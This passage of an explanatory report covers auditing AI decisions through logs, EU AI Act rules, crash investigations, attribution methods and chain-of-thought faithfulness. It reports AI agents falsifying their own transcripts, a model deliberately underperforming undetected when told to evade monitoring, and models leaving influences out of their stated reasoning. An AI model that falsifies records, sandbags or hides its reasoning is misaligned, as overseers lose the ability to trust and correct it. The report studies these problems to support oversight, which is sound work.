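In symbols, hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁), where eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. If the bank had used a cut-off of 75% but changed the logged value to 80% a month later, that entry's hash and every later hash would change. Deleting an entry from the middle would also change every later hash.

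Without the outsider's copy, the bank could edit the entry, recalculate all the later hashes and present a chain with no visible break. Even with the copy, the bank can rewrite anything it has added since it last sent a hash, so sending one every hour protects the log better than sending one every month.

Hash chaining can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the software recorded the wrong cut-off, the chain will preserve the error. Hash chaining also can't reveal a decision that nobody logged, though an applicant's refusal letter might.

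### The EU's logging rules

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and that help the provider and the business using it monitor how it works.

The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. They need not include input data from searches that found no match, so an auditor might be unable to count the people the system missed.

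For a lender, the act leaves the details of logging open. European standards bodies have drafted a logging standard that may supply them, and its public consultation ended on August 20, 2026, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026). The same paper notes that the act defines an AI system in the singular, so a model and the several services it calls count as one system. A log could therefore comply without showing which component failed.

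Both the provider and the business using the system must keep the logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. Other laws, especially data protection laws, may change that period. The duty covers only logs under the company's control, so a bank may not have to keep records that exist only on its vendor's servers.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for many disputes. CK's case over a ten-euro phone contract was already before an Austrian court in 2019, and the Court of Justice of the European Union did not rule until 2025. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer loan applications, and the information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months. The AI Act partly addresses the problem by having banks keep their logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

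The AI Act's logging duty, like its other rules for high-risk systems, takes effect in December 2027 for lending and hiring, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. An authority's right to request the logs does not apply yet either.

### Failures of oversight that event logs miss

The AI Act also requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, a duty separate from logging. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can meet the literal terms of the logging duty and still be useless as evidence that anyone could have overseen the system.

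In the loan record, for example, the entry "approved by Officer 118" would satisfy many auditors, but it would not show whether the officer had the authority to overrule the agent, saw the credit file or knew that the final decision was theirs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from this kind of confusion between people and AI rather than from a single bad output. It calls the missing information the "interaction-trace gap".

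The paper proposes recording when authority passes between a person and the system, whether the system kept to its stated role, and what happened at each point where a person should have checked its work. It also proposes recording how people corrected misunderstandings, who made the final decision, and what the people and the system based their work on.

One of the paper's two illustrations is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. A log of the conversation would prove what the chatbot wrote, but not whether anyone at Air Canada was responsible for checking its answers against the airline's policy. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected that argument.

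The other illustration is an invented hiring process, so the proposal still needs testing in a real company. Staff who know that the log measures how long they spend on a case could wait before clicking. Even so, a bank whose officers approve nearly every refusal within seconds would have trouble arguing that the officers were reviewing the decisions. An ordinary event log might not reveal that pattern.

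### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a Volvo SUV, had an experimental self-driving system and a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the system's data to reconstruct how it had classified the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
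|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
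| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |

The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Someone with only this log would know that the SUV detected an obstacle more than five seconds before the crash and did not slow down for it, but would not know why.

The explanation came from the system's design. Whenever the system reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so after each change its predictions no longer used the evidence that the woman was steadily crossing the road. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

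When the system detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her would have required harder braking than its design allowed. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the system to wait one second before braking in such situations. The SUV traveled about 60 feet in that second. The system then sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The SUV hit her at 39 miles per hour.

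The investigators depended heavily on Uber for this account. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit and a Volvo director as members of the group that examined the system, and Uber supplied the data and the playback. The NTSB compared Uber's data with data from Volvo's built-in recorders, and the two matched on how the vehicle had moved. But Volvo's recorders covered only 8 to 15 seconds and did not contain the classifications. Probably the best reason to trust Uber's data on the classifications is that it made Uber's design look bad.

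Investigators also relied on separate records to establish what the operator had been doing. She told them that she had been using the system's tablet moments before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show, and video from a camera inside the SUV showed her looking down toward the center console 23 times in the last three minutes. An ordinary event log leaves out this kind of evidence about human oversight. Uber could have used it to check on its operators before anyone died, but the NTSB found that the company rarely did.

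### The missing data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In the NTSB's case, the company handed over its data, but the people who sued Tesla over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, did not get the data from that crash for years. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he looked away to find a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked vehicle and then a young couple, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

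Within moments of the crash, the Tesla packaged its sensor and computer data into a "snapshot" and sent it to the company. It then marked its own copy for deletion. Both steps were standard practice. Tesla had the snapshot on its servers, while the Florida Highway Patrol ended up with the damaged computers.

The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched for the snapshot using two identification numbers, found nothing and concluded that the car had never sent it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). The plaintiffs obtained the computers from the police in 2024, and their experts recovered the whole snapshot that October.

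Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, describe how a hacker who took apart Tesla computers as a hobby found the data within minutes, using an exact copy of the computer's contents. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Working from a copy was a sensible precaution, because switching the computer on, as Tesla had proposed, could have triggered a software update and overwritten the evidence.

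Tesla admitted it had the data all along and said it had made an honest mistake. The plaintiffs accused it of hiding evidence, and a Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably acted to delete its copy. In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data. She called its failure negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of getting and testing the data.

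The recovered snapshot let the plaintiffs show the jury a video of what the car had detected. The car registered a vehicle about 170 feet away and a person about 116 feet away, yet planned a path straight through the parked truck. At about 62 miles per hour, it would cover those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The data established what the car had detected but not who was to blame, and both sides used the video to support their case. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, and the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car should have warned him that the road was ending.

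In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million. It is hard to tell how much the dispute over the data contributed to the verdict. An anonymous person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that it probably had a "significant impact". Two experts interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) instead emphasized Tesla's marketing, its weak monitoring of drivers, and its failure to stop people from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

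Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending in its last update, on July 9.

The plaintiffs succeeded only because the police still had a second copy. That may not happen again. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had been tightening its controls and that if a car crashed now, he could not extract the data.

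### Keeping records out of the system's reach

In Tempe and Key Largo, the main risk was that a company would lose or withhold its records. AI agents can also tamper with records. METR found that some of the OpenAI agents it investigated had falsified parts of their own transcripts. Hash chaining would not have exposed this if the false text was already in the transcript when the system calculated the hash.

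Companies should therefore keep an agent's logs where the agent can't write to them, and have separate software record what it does. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) describes one way to do this for coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, saves a transcript on the user's computer. If the agent's requests to its language model pass through an intermediary server, called a gateway, the gateway can record them independently, and an auditor can compare that record with the transcript.

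A gateway can't record everything an agent does. It may record the model's instruction to delete a file on the user's computer, for example, but not whether the deletion succeeded. The operating system would have to record that, again in a place the agent can't reach. The company could still alter or lose both records, so it should send a copy of the most important entries, or at least their hashes, to someone outside the company.

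### What happened, which part did it, and why

Logs are best at establishing what happened. In the loan case, they show which figures the agent sent, that the model returned 77%, and that the officer approved the refusal. The auditor still has to trust that the entries were accurate when the system wrote them, but can compare them with the applicant's letter and the vendor's records.

To find out which component was responsible, the auditor needs the record of each step and often a way to replace one component while keeping the others the same. If correcting a mistake in the credit file raises the score to 84%, the fault was in the data. If the file was right and the bank had meant to set the cut-off at 75%, the fault was in the settings. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated what would have happened if Uber's system had not switched off the car's factory-installed emergency braking. The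 simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly.

Logs show much less about why a model responded as it did. The NTSB could explain why Uber's system kept losing track of the woman's path, because engineers had written the rule that discarded her earlier positions. But the timeline doesn't show what in the sensor readings led the system to classify her as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at the next, and a classifier that learns from examples has no written rule that would explain the change.

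Saving every number the scoring model calculated would not explain its score, because nobody would fully understand how the model used those numbers. If the agent wrote out its reasoning before recommending refusal, the log can prove that it produced that text at 14:02, but not that the text describes what led to the recommendation.

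## Whether explanations of a decision can be trusted

The log of the refused car loan records the model's estimate of a 77% chance of repayment, but not the reason for it. An explanation of the estimate is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it identifies the factors that actually produced the estimate. An explanation can sound sensible without being faithful.

### Dividing a score among the facts

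Feature attribution methods give each fact about the applicant a share of the responsibility for the score. The best known is SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it.

Suppose the model uses only income and the age of the car. The bank compares the refused applicant with an approved one who scored 89%, and runs the model on every combination of their incomes and car ages.

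| Income | Car | Chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicant's | Approved applicant's | 89% |
| Refused applicant's | Approved applicant's | 85% |
| Approved applicant's | Refused applicant's | 87% |
| Refused applicant's | Refused applicant's | 77% |

Swapping in the lower income costs 4 points if the bank does it first, but 10 points if it has already swapped in the older car. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

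income: ½[(89 − 85) + (87 − 77)] = 7 points

car: ½[(89 − 87) + (85 − 77)] = 5 points

The values add up to the whole 12-point difference. A model with 17 inputs has 131,072 possible combinations of its inputs, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the application and collects the model's scores for them. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and presents the weights as the explanation. Because LIME alters the copies at random, two runs can give different explanations. Neither method needs access to the model's parameters.

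The result depends on which applicant the bank uses for comparison. If it picks an approved applicant with the same income and a newer car, who scored 85%, the car accounts for all 8 points of the difference and income for none. The arithmetic is right in both cases, but the main reason for the refusal has changed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that refused applicants should be compared with people who only just qualified, since a refusal letter should explain where someone fell short. The official commentary on Regulation B includes an example of this kind. Wells Fargo researchers proposed a SHAP-like method for refusal letters, which allows such a comparison, but they illustrated it with a much stronger applicant.

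Splitting joint effects can also hide the most useful reason. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card balances add 4 points to a risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method gives 2 points each to the credit history and the balances, so a letter listing two reasons would give the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting the card balances alone would remove 4 points. If the credit bureau had recorded the balances wrongly, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check them.

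### Attributions that disagree

Researchers knew about many of these problems before 2025. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had run into conflicting explanations in their daily work. The study found no principled method that the interviewees used to choose between them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some tasks, including working out what an applicant should change. Running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can work better.

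A company can also fool both methods on purpose. The methods query the model with artificial applicants, some of them implausible, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. A dishonest company could recognize these queries and use a different, harmless model to answer them.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) explains part of the disagreement with a computer-checked proof. Suppose income and rent closely track each other in the training data. Two equally accurate models might then differ, with one relying mainly on income and the other on rent. If the vendor's retraining replaces one model with the other, a ranking of the two factors must either change or be wrong about one of the models. The paper proves that no method can avoid this trade-off except by leaving the two factors unranked. When the bank explains one applicant's decision by one fixed model, it can give up stability,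 but it should expect its stated reasons to change after an update even if its customers haven't.

Correlated inputs may also explain why test results vary so much. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME each failed a faithfulness test 6% of the time on California housing data. On wine data, where the chemical measurements are correlated, the rates were 26% for SHAP and 20% for LIME.

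Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, tried LIME and SHAP on a model trained on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. The methods agreed on eight of the ten most important factors but not on their order. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. The model also relied heavily on the lender's own A-to-G loan grade, which partly reflected past defaults. An explanation that cited the grade but omitted those defaults could therefore describe the model accurately and still mislead people about the decision.

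They then had a small language model turn the attributions into a paragraph for a loan officer. One applicant earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a venture. According to the attributions, the size of the loan raised the risk most. The paragraph left that out and listed the applicant's age, income and purpose as the causes of the risk, though the attributions had scored all three as lowering it. This is a single case from an old model, so it doesn't show how often newer ones make such mistakes. But a program could have caught the error by comparing the paragraph with the numbers, and a lender that uses AI to write its letters should run that check on every letter.

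Even tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results. One common test keeps only the factors an explanation names and checks whether the decision stays the same. Another removes those factors and checks whether the decision changes. Suppose a model refuses anyone with either a missed payment or a very short credit history, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the missed payment passes the first test and fails the second. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three widely used tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A vendor that advertises "faithful" explanations should therefore have to say which test it used and why that test suits the purpose.

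### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as "you would have been approved with an income of $45,000". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using these explanations to help people understand decisions, contest them and get a better result next time.

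The bank can find the income that would have led to approval by raising the figure in the application step by step and rerunning the model until the refusal becomes an approval. This requires only black-box access and reveals very little about the formula. An auditor can check the result with a single query if the vendor has kept the model. In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be a clear enough explanation.

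Several counterfactuals can be true at once, because an applicant can usually reach the cut-off in more than one way. The refused applicant might also have got the loan with a car three years newer or by borrowing $2,000 less. Choosing the smallest change to report requires a subjective judgment, such as whether $3,000 of income is a smaller change than three years on a car.

The bank can therefore choose the least embarrassing explanation. If the model also penalizes older people, "you would have been approved if you were 40" may be just as true as the statement about income. An applicant told only about income would not suspect age discrimination. A true counterfactual shows that one factor could have changed the result, but it doesn't rule out the influence of other factors.

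Treating the explanation as advice also assumes that nothing else changes. An applicant who changes jobs to earn another $3,000 may lose points for being new to the employer, or the vendor may have updated the model by the time the applicant reapplies.

### The model's own account

Language models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. If the bank's agent did this before recommending refusal, the loan officer could read its reasoning. But a model may leave out something that influenced its answer.

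Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models rewarded in training for using hints relied on them more but acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

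Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to a hinted wrong answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a newer DeepSeek model. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases, almost twice its earlier rate, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the AI judge was more lenient. Judging the same answers a second way raised the overall rate to 82.6%, so none of these percentages is precise.

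In a rougher count based on keywords, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. This is the more worrying result for a refused applicant, who normally receives the letter but not the reasoning behind it.

Planted hints are also simpler than the information agents encounter in real tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. The researchers gave each model evidence of a user's preferences, for example about politics, and then asked for advice on a question such as whether to resettle refugees. The evidence came either in the user's message or from a tool, as when an agent looks up emails. The researchers counted how often models that followed the preference wrote that they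 were tailoring the answer to it.

All 15 models did so 8 to 77 percentage points less often when the evidence came from a tool. They also did so less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when they read a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. The bank's agent gets the credit file through a tool, so its reasoning may be least complete about the material that decides the case.

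Omitting an influence doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues from tests on small models that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. That is a fair defense of the steps a model writes down, but it doesn't help someone who suspects discrimination, because that person wants to know about the influence that was left out.

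Models can also do useful work that never appears in the text. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), researchers added meaningless filler before the answer, which gave models room to compute without writing any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that text planted in a model's reasoning changed its answers, but models rarely disclosed this, especially when the planted text was extreme. That study had to leave out closed models because their developers don't publish the full reasoning.

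For those models, outsiders rely largely on the companies' own tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning is "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". That is reassuring about whether the model does what it writes, but a model can follow its stated plan without disclosing what led to it. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall, but concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

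### Tracing the computation

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model instead of relying on the model's own account of them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied a method called circuit tracing to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single neuron in such a model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from 30 million "features". Many of these features respond to one recognizable idea, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the answer.

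The graph is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it by changing the model's internal activity. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features as an intermediate step. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" ones, the answer became "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than an attribution or a written explanation, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the predicted effect.

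They also asked the model to add 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the sum at about 92, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. It had learned to describe addition from texts that people wrote, but training had given it a different way of adding. Its explanation was therefore unfaithful, even though nobody was trying to deceive anyone.

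In another case, the researchers gave the model a problem involving the cosine of a large number and suggested a final answer of 4. The model's written steps looked like a calculation, but the graph showed that it had worked backward from the suggestion. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model gave the cosine as 0.8 to reach 4.

Circuit tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and their published examples are successes. Even in the successful cases, it captured only a small part of the computation. In the cosine case, it couldn't show why the model paid attention to the suggested answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. A loan agent that reads a whole credit file would be far harder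 to trace, and an outside auditor would need white-box access to try.

More recent work suggests a less demanding way to use internal activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a result by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether the model would use a planted hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did as well as an AI monitor that read the full text, and they did better than the monitor once the reasoning was written. An auditor could use such a probe to identify decisions to distrust, though it wouldn't explain them. It might also miss unfamiliar cases, as the lie detectors did in the experiments on auditors' access.

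### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that companies should build models people can read from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, the company could replace the model with it. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and the person affected can't tell when.

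Rudin's best-known example is a list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

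A computer learned these rules from the Broward County data, where they were about as accurate as COMPAS. Eric Loomis could have checked such a prediction in a few seconds. The rules may be unfair, since the first one treats young men differently from young women, but a defendant can see that and object to it.

Simple models don't always match complex ones. Pratama and Tseng compared their complex credit model with logistic regression, a weighted sum like the three-factor loan formula. Among 6,517 test applications, the complex model caught 1,058 of the 1,422 defaults and wrongly flagged 40 people who repaid. Logistic regression caught 949 and wrongly flagged 570. That difference would matter to a bank and to the 530 additional people it would turn away. But logistic regression is only one readable design, and Pratama and Tseng did not report results for a rule list, which might have captured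 more of the pattern. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) recommends using black boxes for high-stakes decisions only when absolutely necessary. Regulators could apply this by requiring lenders to show that they seriously tried a readable model first.

The argument is harder to extend to language and images. A short rule can refer to "prior offenses" because the term has a meaning outside the model, but a single pixel means almost nothing on its own. Nobody has written a short list of rules that can hold a conversation. However, Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where readable models could replace black boxes, so images may be less of an exception than language. A bank can also use a language model to collect documents and draft letters while a readable model makes the decision.

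### What auditors, courts and applicants need

An auditor needs to find faults and confirm them across many decisions. Attributions can help find faults. For example, they might show that a model relies heavily on the lender's own loan grade, which the auditor can then confirm by replay. A model's written reasoning is also worth searching, and METR learned a great deal about OpenAI's agents by doing so. An admission in that reasoning is good evidence of a problem, but the lack of one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Circuit tracing takes too much work for routine audits, though it may be worthwhile for a few important cases.

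A court usually has to decide a narrower question, such as whether the applicant's age made a difference. An independent expert can answer it by rerunning the case with a different age, but detecting a stand-in for age would require other applicants' records. Judges should be wary of attributions, which estimate how much each factor contributed to a decision, because two honest experts could choose different comparison applicants and name different main reasons. They should give even less weight to a language model's own explanation unless other evidence supports it. There would be much less to dispute if the model itself were readable.

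A rejected applicant needs to spot mistakes and learn what to do differently. A line such as "Income: 7 points" helps with neither. A better letter would list the figures the bank used, so that the applicant can correct any errors. It would also give two or three realistic changes that the bank had tested on the model and found would have led to approval.
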